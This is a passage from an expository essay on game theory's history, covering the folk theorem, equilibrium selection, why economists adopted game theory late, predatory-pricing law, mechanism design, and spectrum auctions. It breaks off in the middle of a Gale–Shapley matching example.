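Even a perfect refinement would not determine whether the hunters choose stag or hare. Both equilibria pass all these tests, because a hunter who deviates from either one loses something. Myerson therefore distinguishes refinements, which describe rationality more exactly, from selection criteria, which also depend on some shared feature of the players' culture.

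### Repetition and the folk theorem

Repeating a game can greatly increase its number of equilibria, but suspects who play the prisoner's dilemma for a known number of rounds will still confess throughout. In each round, they get 3 each if both stay silent and 1 each if both confess. If only one confesses, that suspect gets 5 and the other gets 0. The chain-store argument applies because both will confess in the last round whatever happened earlier. Staying silent in the round before therefore gains them nothing later, so they confess then too, and the same reasoning extends back to the first round.

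Now suppose there is no known last round. Let δ, the *discount factor*, be the value today of one unit of payoff in the next round. A δ of 0.9 can mean that the players are slightly impatient, or that the game has a 10% chance of ending after every round. Each player follows a simple plan: stay silent until someone confesses, then confess forever. A player who keeps to it gets

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

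Confessing brings 5 once and 1 in every later round:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

If we multiply both totals by 1 − δ, staying silent is at least as good as confessing when 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ = 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least ½. At exactly ½, both plans have a total value of 6. The punishment is also credible, because if one player is going to confess forever, the other can do no better than confess too.

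The same reasoning applies to the two owners of the mineral springs, whose agreement to bring 25 barrels each seemed to need a court to enforce it. An owner who cheats earns about $1,406 once instead of $1,250. If both then return to Cournot's quantities, each earns about $1,111 from then on. Under that threat, they can keep the agreement without a court when δ is at least about 0.53.

James Friedman proved in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (1971) that sufficiently patient players can sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than an equilibrium of the one-round game does. They do so by threatening to return to that equilibrium forever if anyone deviates.

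A player's *reservation level* is the lowest average payoff to which the others can hold that player. The *folk theorem* says that if the players are patient enough, an infinitely repeated game has an equilibrium for every combination of average payoffs that some pattern of play could produce and that gives each player more than their reservation level. The theorem got its name because game theorists knew a version of it before anyone published a proof.

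The reservation level in the prisoner's dilemma is 1, since a player can always confess. The theorem therefore covers both mutual silence and an arrangement in which both suspects stay silent in 40% of rounds and only the second confesses in the other 60%. Under that arrangement, the first suspect averages 1.2 per round and the second 4.2. The first accepts this because permanent confession would be slightly worse, averaging 1.

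The original folk theorem concerned Nash equilibrium and allowed threats that nobody would want to carry out. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, showed when it also holds for subgame perfect equilibrium. Suppose one spring owner brings 50 barrels and the other 25, earning $1,250 and $625. Threatening to return to Cournot's quantities would not deter the smaller owner, who would earn more at those quantities. But either owner can reduce the other's profit to zero by bringing 100 barrels. In Fudenberg and Maskin's construction, if either owner cheats, both bring 100 barrels for a fixed number of rounds and then return to the original arrangement. An owner who refuses to take part restarts the punishment, so patient owners prefer to complete it.

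This works for any two-player game. With three or more players, they may be unable to all punish one another at once, and those who punish may need a reward for doing so. Fudenberg and Maskin therefore add a condition they call full dimensionality, which requires that each player's payoff can vary separately from the others'. In their example of a game that fails this condition, three players each choose between two actions, and all get 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. Any two of them can hold the third to 0 by choosing differently from each other. Yet no subgame perfect equilibrium of the repeated game gives an average payoff below ¼, because nobody can reward the punishers without rewarding the offender equally.

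Fudenberg and Maskin also showed that reputation models have less predictive power than they seem to. Kreps and Wilson obtained a nearly unique prediction by assuming a particular doubt, that the chain might enjoy fighting. In a long game with a known end, a small chance of some other odd type can support other outcomes, and in two-player games a suitable choice of type can support approximately any outcome that the folk theorem allows.

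### What is left to explain?

A theory that allows both mutual silence and lasting exploitation doesn't predict which will happen. Someone who explains a cartel as one equilibrium of a repeated game could explain a price war the same way.

However, the theory does show that cooperation requires players to care enough about the future, notice cheating, and have no known last round. If the other player discovers a confession only after two rounds, the cheat collects 5 twice, and mutual silence requires 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ², or a δ of at least about 0.71 instead of 0.5. We can therefore predict that secret price cuts make a cartel harder to sustain, even if we can't predict whether a given industry will form one. The theory also shows that people can keep agreements without a court or any concern for each other, and that groups in identical circumstances may settle into different customs. Von Neumann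 and Morgenstern had similarly left the choice among stable divisions to a standard of behaviour.

Some theorists think even the range of outcomes the theory permits is too wide. After one suspect confesses, both would gain by forgiving the offence and starting afresh, and they will be tempted to do so if they can talk. A suspect who expects forgiveness has less reason to stay silent. Theorists can rule out some equilibria by requiring punishments that the players would not agree to abandon, but they have disagreed about how to define this requirement.

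### Choosing one equilibrium

Harsanyi and Selten's 1988 book *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* gives a method for choosing one equilibrium in every finite game. Two of its criteria conflict in the stag hunt. The stag equilibrium *payoff-dominates* the hare equilibrium because both hunters get more. The hare equilibrium *risk-dominates* the stag equilibrium, which here means that hare is the better choice for a hunter who thinks her partner is equally likely to choose either, because hare yields 3 and stag yields 2 on average. Harsanyi and Selten gave priority to payoff dominance and so chose the stag equilibrium. The main objection is that rationality alone does not require this ranking. Harsanyi later dropped payoff dominance in favour of risk dominance.

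In 1993 Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme derived risk dominance from uncertainty about payoffs. Suppose the hare is worth *X*, and each hunter has a slightly inaccurate private estimate of *X*. A hunter whose estimate is well above 4 hunts hare whatever her partner does. If her estimate is just below 4, she thinks there is about an even chance that her partner's is higher. Stag is then worth only about 2 to her, so she hunts hare too. The same reasoning then applies to slightly lower estimates, and so on down to *X* = 2. A similar argument starts from negative values of *X*, where stag is certainly better, and works up to the same point. In this *global game*, hunters choose hare when their estimates are above 2 and stag when they are below. If the hare is worth 3, even very slight uncertainty about its value is therefore enough to make both hunters choose hare.

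The argument resembles Rubinstein's electronic mail game, in which remote doubts also spread until they determine what everyone does. The argument's weakness is that its result depends on the kind of doubt the players have. If they also see a sufficiently accurate public estimate, there can again be several equilibria. In games with more players or actions, the selected equilibrium may depend on the exact distribution of the errors.

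Evolution and learning can select an equilibrium without hunters reasoning about each other. If people copy whatever has been earning more, a population in which more than three quarters hunt stag will move towards stag, and any other will move towards hare. To predict the outcome, the analyst therefore has to know where the population began. In the early 1990s several economists added rare random mistakes to this process. In a population of 100 stag hunters, 26 simultaneous mistakes are enough to tip everyone towards hare, but it takes about 76 to tip them back. Over a very long period, the population therefore spends nearly all its time at the risk-dominant equilibrium, where everyone hunts hare. But a population that starts with stag can take extremely long to get there. If each hunter errs independently 1% of the time, the chance of 26 or more mistakes in a given round is less than one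 in a billion billion billion.

Thomas Schelling took a different approach in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people where they would go to meet someone in New York if they had not agreed on a place, and many chose Grand Central Station. Any spot in the city is an equilibrium if both people expect it, and the payoffs are the same everywhere, so the calculations above would not help them choose. People succeed by looking for a *focal point*, an option that stands out to both of them and that each expects the other to notice. But nobody has a general theory of what stands out. Many of Schelling's respondents lived in or near New Haven and would have arrived by train at Grand Central, while two people used to arriving by bus might have waited for each other somewhere else.

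## Why did economists make little use of game theory for thirty years?

Reviewers in the 1940s expected von Neumann and Morgenstern's book to change economics quickly. The mathematician Arthur Copeland thought posterity might count it among the major scientific achievements of the half-century, and the economist Jacob Marschak wrote that "ten more such books and the progress of economics is assured". In March 1946 the *New York Times* ran a front-page story about it. Most economic theorists had accepted expected utility by the early 1950s, but few economists used game theory until about 1980.

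### How long was the delay?

According to a count that Giocoli cites, articles in academic journals from 1966 to 1983 cited Nash's one-page paper of 1950 only 63 times and von Neumann's 1928 paper only 50 times. These figures probably exaggerate the neglect, because an author could cite Nash's longer article of 1951 or the 1944 book instead. For *Eponymy and Obliteration by Incorporation*, McCain (2011) searched for publications from 1950 to 2008 that cited either of two papers by Nash or used the phrase "Nash equilibrium". Of the almost 5,300 she found, half had appeared since 2002. Academic publishing also grew over this period, but hardly enough to account for such a late peak.

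The theory should have been most useful for studying oligopoly, where a few firms watch one another. Graciani (2023), in *Adding a “Non-” in Cooperative Game Theory*, measured the share of economics papers on duopoly and oligopoly that mentioned the word "game". That share rose in the late 1950s, rose again and partly fell back between 1965 and 1975, and then rose steeply in the early 1980s.

Textbooks changed even later. Guillermo Owen's *Game Theory* (1968) spent about one page on noncooperative games with more than two players. Giocoli treats David Kreps's *A Course in Microeconomic Theory* (1990) as the landmark. It begins with ten chapters of standard material and then teaches game theory and the economics of information at length.

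### Faster uptake elsewhere

Mathematicians outside economics found uses for the theory within a few years. In October 1947 George Dantzig, who worked on planning problems for the US Air Force, described linear programming to von Neumann. Von Neumann saw that these problems have the same structure as two-person zero-sum games, and that each is paired with a second problem. Suppose a factory wants to know which products will earn the most profit from its limited timber and steel. The paired problem is to assign values to the timber and steel so that their total value is as low as possible, while the materials in each product are still worth at least the profit it brings. The highest profit equals the lowest total value, for the same reason that the highest guarantee equals the lowest ceiling in the minimax theorem. By 1952 economists were using linear programming to plan the blending of aviation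 fuel.

Mathematicians at RAND applied zero-sum games to military problems such as duels. Suppose two pilots fly towards each other with one bullet each, and their aim improves as they approach. A pilot who fires and misses will lose, because the other can then wait until he is certain to hit. If you fire now, you win with probability *p*, your chance of hitting. If you wait and the other pilot fires, you win with probability 1 − *q*, his chance of missing. So both pilots should fire when *p* + *q* reaches 1, even if one is a much better shot.

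Most game theory textbooks of the 1950s came out of RAND. But the armed forces wanted solutions to practical problems, and researchers soon realized that game theory would not provide them, according to Graciani, who draws on Robert Leonard's history. The theory was useful mainly as a reminder to consider what the enemy might do.

Linear programming and the duels both used the most complete part of the theory, which covers two sides with opposed interests. Economists had less use for that part because two firms in a market can usually both gain by keeping prices high.

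### What held economists back?

Few economists in the 1950s knew much mathematics, which surely slowed them down. But a small game like the one about the two mineral springs needs only school algebra, and even the economists who knew the most mathematics made little use of games. In 1954 Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu used Nash's ideas to prove that, under certain conditions, an economy has prices at which demand does not exceed supply in any market. They imagined an additional player who sets prices and whose payoff is the value of unmet demand. This player raises the price of anything scarce, so nothing is in short supply at an equilibrium. Arrow and Debreu were studying markets where everyone takes prices as given, so they used Nash's mathematics without studying strategic behaviour.

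Game theory's focus on coalitions may also have put economists off. Okada writes in *The History and Present State of Game Theory* that cooperative games were the main field until the end of the 1960s. These games assume that someone enforces agreements, so they describe firms poorly in a country where price-fixing is illegal.

Graciani's study of textbooks helps explain why game theorists themselves neglected noncooperative games. In the 1950s they mostly studied two-person games, where Nash's equilibrium looked like a generalization of von Neumann's minimax theorem. When they studied games with more players, they preferred problems about coalitions because these were harder. Nash had already proved that every finite game has an equilibrium, but nobody knew whether every cooperative game had a stable set. Anatol Rapoport's 1970 textbook on games with many players left out noncooperative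 games and even analysed a three-person prisoner's dilemma in terms of coalitions.

The dates fit this explanation fairly well, since Lucas found his game without a stable set in the late 1960s and noncooperative games spread in the following decade. But it explains mathematicians' priorities better than economists'. Economists were willing to use cooperative games when these helped with a question they already cared about, and they did adopt one idea about coalitions, the core. In 1963 Debreu and Herbert Scarf showed that as more copies of the same traders join an economy, the core shrinks towards the outcomes of competitive markets.

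In the 1950s economists also cared about how markets reach equilibrium, and Giocoli considers this the main reason they neglected Nash. In the 1930s Friedrich Hayek, John Hicks and others had left open how people revise their plans until the plans fit together. Nash's mass-action interpretation offered an answer, but he left it in his unpublished thesis. He also published his papers on equilibrium in journals that few economists read, while his two articles in *Econometrica* were about bargaining.

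The game theorist Ken Binmore took the opposite view, that publishing the missing pages would have harmed Nash's idea because they resembled Cournot's much-ridiculed account of two sellers who keep adjusting to each other's last move. He thought Nash's definition appealed to economists because it let them discuss an equilibrium without explaining how anyone reached it. Giocoli replies that most economists who studied oligopoly in the 1950s still wanted that explanation. When the economist Martin Shubik presented Cournot's solution as a Nash equilibrium in 1959, he admitted that this did not explain how or why the sellers would reach it, and few economists followed him.

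Nash's missing pages appeared in print only in the mid-1990s, when his equilibrium was already standard in graduate courses. Economists therefore adopted the concept without his answer, and by then, as Giocoli notes, they had largely stopped studying adjustment. Giocoli's explanation seems right for the 1950s, but Binmore's may describe the economists of the 1980s better.

Luce and Raiffa gave another reason for caution in their influential 1957 textbook. They thought von Neumann and Morgenstern went too far by allowing every coalition, and that Nash went too far the other way by allowing none. In their view, a realistic theory would include the limits that law, custom and morality place on who can form coalitions. They also hoped someone would find a plausible condition that left only one equilibrium in each game.

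Their verdict may have prolonged the neglect, but it came too late to have started it. Leonid Hurwicz, an economist who had reviewed the 1944 book warmly, was already complaining in 1953 that Nash's concept gave players no good reason to choose their equilibrium strategies. By the mid-1980s economists were adopting game theory in large numbers, even though no one had solved the problem of multiple equilibria and the folk theorem had made it worse.

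### New tools and new problems

Buyers of used cars, insurers and employers all deal with people who know something they don't. Game theorists had no workable way to analyse such situations until Harsanyi published his method in 1967–68. The lack of a method is a good explanation for the first two decades of neglect, but economists made little use of Harsanyi's for another ten years.

In the 1970s, economists found problems that needed game theory. In 1970 George Akerlof showed how a market for used cars can collapse when only the sellers know which cars are bad. Michael Spence analysed education as a signal of ability in 1973, and in 1976 Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz studied insurers who offer different contracts so that customers reveal their risk by choosing among them. Each of these problems had its own model. Myerson, quoted by Giocoli, explains that economists could then treat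 them all as examples of Harsanyi's games and apply what they learned from one to the others. Buell (2000) reports Kreps's similar view that game theory provided the way to solve puzzles raised by the economics of information.

Economists also had to get used to players who assign probabilities to each other's thoughts. Von Neumann had rejected this approach, and most statisticians rejected Savage's version of it for their own work. Giocoli says he doesn't know how it became normal in economics, but he suspects it spread through business schools. Harsanyi published in *Management Science* instead of an economics journal. Robert Wilson learned this kind of decision theory at Harvard Business School from Raiffa, the co-author of the negative verdict of 1957. At Stanford's business school, Wilson then taught or worked with many of the leading game theorists of the 1980s.

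Selten's work took even longer to spread. He introduced subgame perfection in German in 1965, and it became widely known only after he published an article in English ten years later. James Friedman used equivalent reasoning in his 1971 paper on repeated games without citing Selten. Graciani conjectures that Friedman had heard of the idea at Berkeley, where Selten circulated an English version in 1967–68. Friedman's textbook *Oligopoly and the Theory of Games* (1977) then showed economists how firms could collude without an enforceable contract.

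Meanwhile, general equilibrium theory, the study of all markets at once, was losing its appeal. It had attracted many of the best mathematical economists since the 1950s. Between 1972 and 1974, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Debreu proved that even if every consumer is perfectly rational, total demand can respond to prices in almost any way. An economy might therefore have many equilibria, and its prices might never settle at any of them. Giocoli mentions the suggestion that this disappointment drove talented theorists into game theory. The timing fits, but those theorists found many equilibria in game theory too, so the new problems they could solve were probably a bigger reason for the move.

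Many of those problems came from *mechanism design*, the study of how to choose rules when the participants have private information. A *mechanism* is a set of rules that turns participants' messages or bids into an outcome. Hurwicz had studied mechanisms since 1960, and in 1972 he proved that in an ordinary exchange economy, no mechanism that people would join voluntarily can both make honesty best for everyone, whatever the others do, and always produce an efficient outcome. Economists responded by requiring only that honesty be best for each person if the others are honest too, which makes honesty a Bayesian equilibrium. Between 1977 and 1979 several of them independently proved a version of the *revelation principle*, which says that any equilibrium outcome of any mechanism can also arise from one in which people report their information truthfully. For example, suppose every bidder in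 an auction offers half of what the item is worth to her. The auctioneer could instead ask for the full values and halve them, and honesty would then serve the bidders as well as halving did before. Designers could therefore consider only mechanisms that reward honesty, but they first had to learn Harsanyi's theory.

Even in 1980, Andrew Schotter and Gerhard Schwödiauer wrote in a survey quoted by Graciani that game theory was not "doing much more than generalizing the results obtained already" by Cournot, Bertrand and other early writers on oligopoly. Buell dates the rapid adoption of game theory to the early 1970s, earlier than Giocoli does. Her article is from Stanford's business school and describes the work of the school's own faculty, so the earlier date may fit Wilson and his students better than economists in general.

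### Predatory pricing in economics and in court

A legal dispute gave game theorists another use for the new tools. From the late 1930s to the 1960s, economists at Harvard argued that markets with few firms tend to have high prices and weak competition. American courts applied similar reasoning in antitrust cases, which concern monopolies and agreements that restrict trade. Economists at the University of Chicago objected that the largest firms might simply be the most efficient. In *GTE Sylvania* (1977), the Supreme Court accepted a Chicago argument and ended the automatic ban on manufacturers restricting how their dealers sell. Courts then had to judge each case by its effects.

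The two schools also disagreed about predatory pricing, in which a firm cuts prices at a loss to drive out its rivals and then raises them. In the traditional view, a large firm could do this because it could afford to lose money for longer. John McGee, a Chicago economist, argued in 1958 that it would rarely pay. A small rival could borrow to survive the price war, and the large firm would usually do better to buy the rival than to fight. In 1975 two Harvard scholars, Phillip Areeda and Donald Turner, proposed that courts presume a price unlawful if it was below average variable cost, the cost per unit of materials, labour and other inputs that vary with output. But this rule did not explain why a rational firm would set such a price, which was McGee's question.

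At first, game theory supported McGee, because the chain in Selten's paradox never fights. The 1982 reputation models of Kreps and Wilson and of Milgrom and Roberts reversed this conclusion by making rivals slightly unsure about the chain. Other economists studied lenders' doubts. A bank that can't tell whether a new firm is losing money because of a price war or bad management may stop lending to it, so the firm may not be able to borrow as McGee assumed. Giocoli stresses that all these models depend on uncertainty. There would be no price wars if everyone knew how they would end, because rivals wouldn't enter if a price war would succeed and no firm would start one that would fail.

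In *Matsushita* (1986), American television makers accused Japanese competitors of conspiring to sell below cost. The Supreme Court was not persuaded, writing that "predatory pricing schemes are rarely tried, and even more rarely successful".

Government economists were more receptive. By 2000, according to Buell, they could use models of reputation to examine whether American Airlines accepted losses on some routes to scare off low-cost carriers. The government lost its case against the airline in 2001 and again on appeal in 2003, although the appeal judges acknowledged that newer economic research had made predatory pricing more plausible.

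Giocoli is tempted to conclude that the wish to answer the Chicago school helped cause the boom in game theory, and the dates match closely. But Kreps and Wilson were also solving a puzzle that Selten had set for game theorists, so the legal dispute may have drawn readers to their work rather than prompted it. Giocoli changed his mind several times about what mattered most, from refinements to antitrust and then to mechanism design, before settling on a combination of all three.

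### Was Nash a turning point?

In *Nash Equilibrium and the History of Economic Theory*, Myerson (1999) calls Nash's work one of the great breakthroughs in the history of social science. He argues that economists before Nash had only one general method, the theory of prices, so they studied mainly the production and distribution of goods. Noncooperative games let later economists study incentives in any institution, including courts, parliaments and families.

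Giocoli agrees that Nash's equilibrium broke with earlier economics, but he thinks the break counted against it for many years. He also notes that economists often claim Nash finally made precise the idea of rational behaviour that economics had always used. If so, it is hard to see why his work was also a revolution, or why economists ignored it for so long.

Myerson is right about how much economics eventually changed, but Nash's paper did not cause that change alone. Most of the applications that persuaded economists to use game theory in the 1980s needed Harsanyi's types, and Giocoli thinks Harsanyi was the most important figure in game theory after the 1950s.

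Other parts of the theory also took a long time to come into wide use, as the approximate dates below show. For expected utility, Nash equilibrium and Bayesian games, "wide use" means that economists used them in their own research. For auctions and matching, it means that public bodies or professions adopted rules that economists had helped to design. Matching is unusual because American hospitals began assigning new doctors in 1952 by essentially the same procedure that David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published ten years later.

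| Idea | Formal statement | First wide use | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 1944, with the proof in 1947 | About 1952, as the standard model of choice under risk | 8 years |
| Nash equilibrium | 1950 | About 1980, in the study of oligopoly | 30 years |
| Bayesian games | 1967–68 | About 1980, in mechanism design and models of predatory pricing | 12 years |
| Auctions | 1961, by William Vickrey | 1994, in US sales of radio spectrum | 33 years |
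| Matching | 1962, by Gale and Shapley | 1998, in the redesigned assignment of US doctors to hospitals | 36 years |

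## What has been built with game theory?

Game theorists usually start from the rules of a game and work out how people will play it. Mechanism designers instead start from a result they want, such as a radio licence going to the firm that can make the best use of it, and look for rules under which self-interested people will bring it about. Since the 1990s, public bodies have used such rules to sell radio spectrum, place new doctors in hospitals, assign children to schools and arrange kidney exchanges.

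### Rules that make honesty pay

A designer usually needs information that people have a reason to hide. A farmer who would gain a lot from a shared drainage ditch may claim to care little about it so that his neighbours pay for it. In 1972 Hurwicz called a mechanism *incentive-compatible* if each participant does best by reporting private information truthfully, whatever the others report. Economists now call such a mechanism *strategy-proof*, and also use "incentive-compatible" for mechanisms where truthful reporting is best only if the others are truthful too.

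The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) sketches a proof of the revelation principle, which lets designers consider only mechanisms in which people report their types honestly. Given any equilibrium of any mechanism, a clerk could offer to play on everyone's behalf. You would tell the clerk your type, and the clerk would send the message that type sends in the equilibrium. If you lied, the clerk would send another type's message. You could have sent that message yourself in the original game but chose not to, so you have no reason to lie now.

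Few real institutions employ such a clerk. The revelation principle is most useful for proving that something is impossible, because if no mechanism that gives people reason to be honest can produce a result, no other mechanism can either. The philosopher Allan Gibbard stated the earliest version in 1973. He and the economist Mark Satterthwaite separately proved a related theorem about voting. If at least three options can win and voters may rank them in any order, the only rule under which no voter can ever gain by lying is to let one fixed person decide. Auction designers can do better because they know more about what participants want, namely that every bidder would rather pay less.

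### Two bidders and a painting

Suppose two people bid for a painting. Each knows what it is worth to her, somewhere between 0 and 1 (in millions of dollars). All she knows about her rival's value is that it is equally likely to be anywhere in that range.

In 1961 the economist William Vickrey studied a sealed-bid auction in which the higher bidder wins but pays the lower bid. If a bidder values a painting at 0.6 and her rival bids 0.5, an honest bid of 0.6 wins and gains her 0.1, and no other winning bid would change the price. If he bids 0.7, she could win only by paying more than the painting is worth to her. Bidding 0.4 instead of 0.6 would change the result only if he bid between those amounts, and then she would lose a painting she could have bought for less than its value to her. Bidding her true value is therefore best whatever he bids, because her bid affects whether she wins but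 not what she pays.

In a first-price auction, where the winner pays her own bid, an honest bidder never gains anything. Suppose her rival bids half his value. If she bids *b*, she wins when his value is below 2*b*, which has a probability of 2*b*. If the painting is worth *v* to her, her expected gain is

2*b*(*v* − *b*),

which is highest at *b* = *v*/2. So if each expects the other to bid half, each does best to bid half too, and this is a Bayesian equilibrium.

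The higher of the two values averages 2/3 and the lower averages 1/3. The seller receives the lower value in the second-price auction and half the higher value in the first-price auction, so the average revenue is 1/3 in both.

Myerson gave a general explanation in 1981. In any auction where the bidder with the higher value always wins, a bidder with value *v* wins with probability *v*. Someone with a slightly higher value could copy her bids and gain the extra value whenever those bids won, so a bidder's expected gain must rise with her value at a rate equal to her chance of winning. If a bidder with a value of 0 gains nothing, a bidder with value *v* expects to gain *v*²/2, which averages 1/6 over all possible values. The painting is worth 2/3 on average to the winner, and the two bidders together expect to gain 1/3, so the seller gets the other 1/3 on average.

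This *revenue equivalence* holds only if the bidders don't mind risk and their values come independently from the same range. A seller can raise the second-price auction's average revenue from 1/3 to 5/12 by refusing bids below ½, but then nobody gets the painting one time in four.

Vickrey also assumed that bidders would learn nothing about an item's value to them from knowing its value to someone else. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Improvements to auction theory and inventions of new auction formats* (2020), this is rare in practice. When oil companies bid for the same unexplored tract, the oil is worth about the same to all of them, and the company with the most optimistic estimate tends to win and pay too much. Economists call this the *winner's curse*. Wilson worked out how far companies should lower their bids to allow for it. Milgrom and Robert Weber showed in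 1982 that sellers generally raise more from an open auction in such cases, because bidders can learn from one another's bids and bid less cautiously.

### What no rules can achieve

Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves extended Vickrey's idea to shared goods in the early 1970s. Suppose a ditch costs 90 and three farmers value it at 50, 40 and 20. They dig it if their reported values add up to more than the cost, and each pays the cost minus what the other two reported. Here they pay 30, 20 and 0. A farmer's report can affect whether they dig the ditch but not his own price, so he gains nothing by lying. However, the payments total only 50, which doesn't cover the cost of the ditch.

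A later mechanism balances the budget, but some people would rather not take part in it. If everyone must consent, the chance that a shared project gets funded can fall towards zero as the group grows. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences suggests that this may help explain why English villages drained their marshes earlier than French villages, where the decision had to be unanimous.

In 1983 Myerson and Satterthwaite found a similar obstacle to ordinary trade. Suppose a seller values a painting at *w* and a buyer values it at *v*. Each value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and each person knows only their own. They should trade whenever *v* is larger than *w*. The buyer would then trade with probability *v*, so by Myerson's earlier argument she must gain at least 1/6 on average, and so must the seller. Together they need at least 1/3, but trading increases the painting's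 value by only 1/6 on average. So no rules can make them trade whenever they should unless an outsider pays the difference or somebody takes part at a loss.

The buyer and seller can each name a price and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's is higher. In one equilibrium, except at extreme values, a seller with value *w* asks 2*w*/3 + 1/4 and a buyer with value *v* bids 2*v*/3 + 1/12, so they trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. For example, a seller with a value of 0.4 asks about 0.52 and a buyer with a value of 0.6 bids about 0.48. They don't trade, although both would gain at a price of 0.5. This equilibrium captures about 84% of the possible gains, and Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no mechanism does better without a subsidy. But the same rules have infinitely many other equilibria, including some with no trade. Eric Maskin studied how to design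 mechanisms in which every equilibrium is good.

A government has good reason to give a radio licence to the firm that values it most from the start. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem shows that if another firm receives the licence first, it may never sell it to the firm that values it most.

### Selling the airwaves

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US regulator, used to give licences away, first through hearings about who deserved them and later by lottery. In 1989 a group of dentists won the right to run a mobile phone network on Cape Cod and sold it to Southwestern Bell for $41 million. Congress authorised auctions in 1993.

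A licence's value to a firm can depend on which other licences it wins. A firm may want Philadelphia only if it also gets New York, or it may want either of two similar frequencies in the same city. If the FCC sold licences one at a time, firms would have to bid on the early ones without knowing what the later ones would cost. Milgrom and Wilson, and separately McAfee, proposed selling them all at once over many rounds. In each round, firms can raise the bid on any licence. The FCC then announces the highest bids, and bidding on every licence stays open until a round passes with no new bids. Because every firm might otherwise wait to see what the others did, Milgrom and Wilson added an *activity rule*, under which a firm that doesn't bid for enough spectrum early on loses the right to bid for as much later.

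The first auction, in July 1994, sold ten paging licences in 47 rounds for $617 million. Another, which ended in March 1995, sold 99 mobile phone licences for about $7 billion. By 2000, the auctions had raised more than $20 billion, according to John McMillan, an economist who advised the FCC. He told Buell that they were "a rare example of public policy flowing directly from academic research".

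In 1996, the FCC held a spectrum auction reserved for smaller firms and let them pay in instalments. They bid over $10 billion, but the largest bidder, NextWave, went bankrupt, and much of the spectrum lay idle for years while the courts decided who owned it.

Other countries had worse failures. New Zealand used second-price auctions in 1990 without minimum prices. One firm bid NZ$100,000 and paid NZ$6. A student bid NZ$1 for a local television licence and paid nothing, because nobody else bid. Vickrey proved that honest bidding is best under such rules, but his theorem doesn't guarantee that the second-highest bid will be large.

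In a 1999 German auction of ten blocks of spectrum, Mannesmann opened with 18.18 million marks per megahertz on five blocks and 20 million on the other five. Any new bid had to be at least 10% higher, and 18.18 million plus 10% is almost exactly 20 million. Mannesmann's rival T-Mobil understood this as an offer to share the blocks equally at 20 million. It bid that amount on the cheaper five, and the auction ended. In 2000 Switzerland offered four licences, but only four bidders were left when the auction began, so they paid the minimum price. Switzerland raised about €20 per inhabitant, compared with about €650 in Britain that spring. The economist Paul Klemperer, who helped design the British sale, concluded that attracting enough bidders and preventing collusion matter more than the finer points of auction theory.

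The most ambitious American design was the *incentive auction* of 2016–17, in which the FCC bought frequencies from television stations and sold them to mobile phone companies. It offered each station a price for going off the air and lowered that price round by round. A station that refused an offer kept broadcasting, possibly on a different channel. Before each reduction, a computer checked whether the station could still fit among those staying on the air, subject to over two million restrictions on which pairs of stations could use which channels. If it couldn't, its price stopped falling.

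The FCC first tried to clear 126 megahertz. Broadcasters wanted $86 billion and the phone companies offered $23 billion, so the FCC reduced the target three times. It eventually cleared 84 megahertz, collected $19.8 billion and paid about $10 billion to 175 stations. An owner of one station could safely refuse any price below what the station was worth to her and accept any price above it. But some investment firms had bought many stations in advance, and an owner of several could raise the price of some by keeping others out of the auction.

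A spectrum auction in 2021 raised a record $81 billion, but the FCC's authority to hold auctions lapsed in 2023. *AWS-3 Auction Concludes With Bids Totalling $3.5 billion* (Neenan, 2026) reports that Congress has since restored it and that the FCC must sell at least 800 megahertz by 2034. The AWS-3 auction, in June 2026, was the first in four years. The FCC's *Public Reporting System* records 72 rounds, 17 qualified bidders and seven winners, who paid about $3.57 billion for 200 licences. Verizon accounted for 88.5% of the total, according to Telco Magazine's *FCC Reaps More Than US$3.5bn From AWS-3 Spectrum Auction* (2026). The next large sale is due by July 2027.

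### How much of this was theory?

The Nobel committee gave Milgrom and Wilson the 2020 economics prize partly for inventing new auction formats. The philosopher Francesco Guala gives theory less credit. In *Building Economic Machines* (2001), he argues that no theorem covered an auction like the FCC's spectrum auction, and that the designers combined pieces of theory with laboratory experiments. Charles Plott and his colleagues at Caltech ran trial auctions with students to compare rules and find faults in the software. They had to test the whole design because rules that work well separately can work badly together.

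Guala is right about the missing theorem. Suppose firm X wants two licences that are worth 10 together and nothing separately, while firm Y wants only one and would pay up to 6 for either. The pair should go to X. But Y will keep bidding for whichever licence is cheaper until both cost 6, so X would have to pay 12. If X stops earlier, it may be left with one useless licence. Milgrom published a proof in 2000 that the format works well if firms treat licences as substitutes and bid straightforwardly. The proof doesn't cover the case of New York and Philadelphia, which was one of the main reasons for selling the licences in the same auction.

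The historian of economics Edward Nik-Khah stresses that Milgrom and Wilson worked for Pacific Bell, that McAfee worked for another phone company, and that other firms hired their own experts. In *A Tale of Two Auctions* (2008), he argues that the auction design served the companies better than the public. Congress had asked the FCC to spread licences among many kinds of owners, including small firms and women- and minority-owned businesses, and he thinks the auctions failed by that standard. The experts also disagreed in ways that suited their clients. Companies planning a national network had reason to want bids on whole packages of licences, which would have protected firm X. Regional companies had reason to oppose package bids, which the FCC rejected in 1994 as too complicated.

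Nobody knows what the same licences would have earned under other rules, so the revenue doesn't settle the dispute. The British and Swiss auctions of 2000 used similar rules and had very different results. The evidence that theory contributed is stronger for particular rules. The designers predicted that bidders would want to wait, and they added the activity rule to prevent this before anyone had lost money that way. They could use theory to identify what might go wrong, but not to determine which complete set of rules was best. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences itself compares auction design to engineering a bridge for a particular site.

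### Matching without prices

A hospital can't simply sell a training post to the highest bidder, because it cares which doctor it gets. In 1962 Gale and Shapley showed how to match two groups using only their rankings of each other. Suppose three doctors and three hospitals with one post each have these preferences, from best to worst:

| Doctor | Ranking | Hospital | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | City, Lake, Hill | City | Eli, Farah, Dina |
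| Eli | Lake, City, Hill | Lake | Dina, Eli, Farah |
| Farah | City, Lake, Hill | Hill | Dina, Eli, Farah |

Each doctor applies to her or his favourite hospital. Hospitals provisionally hold the best applicant so far and reject the rest, who apply to their next choices:

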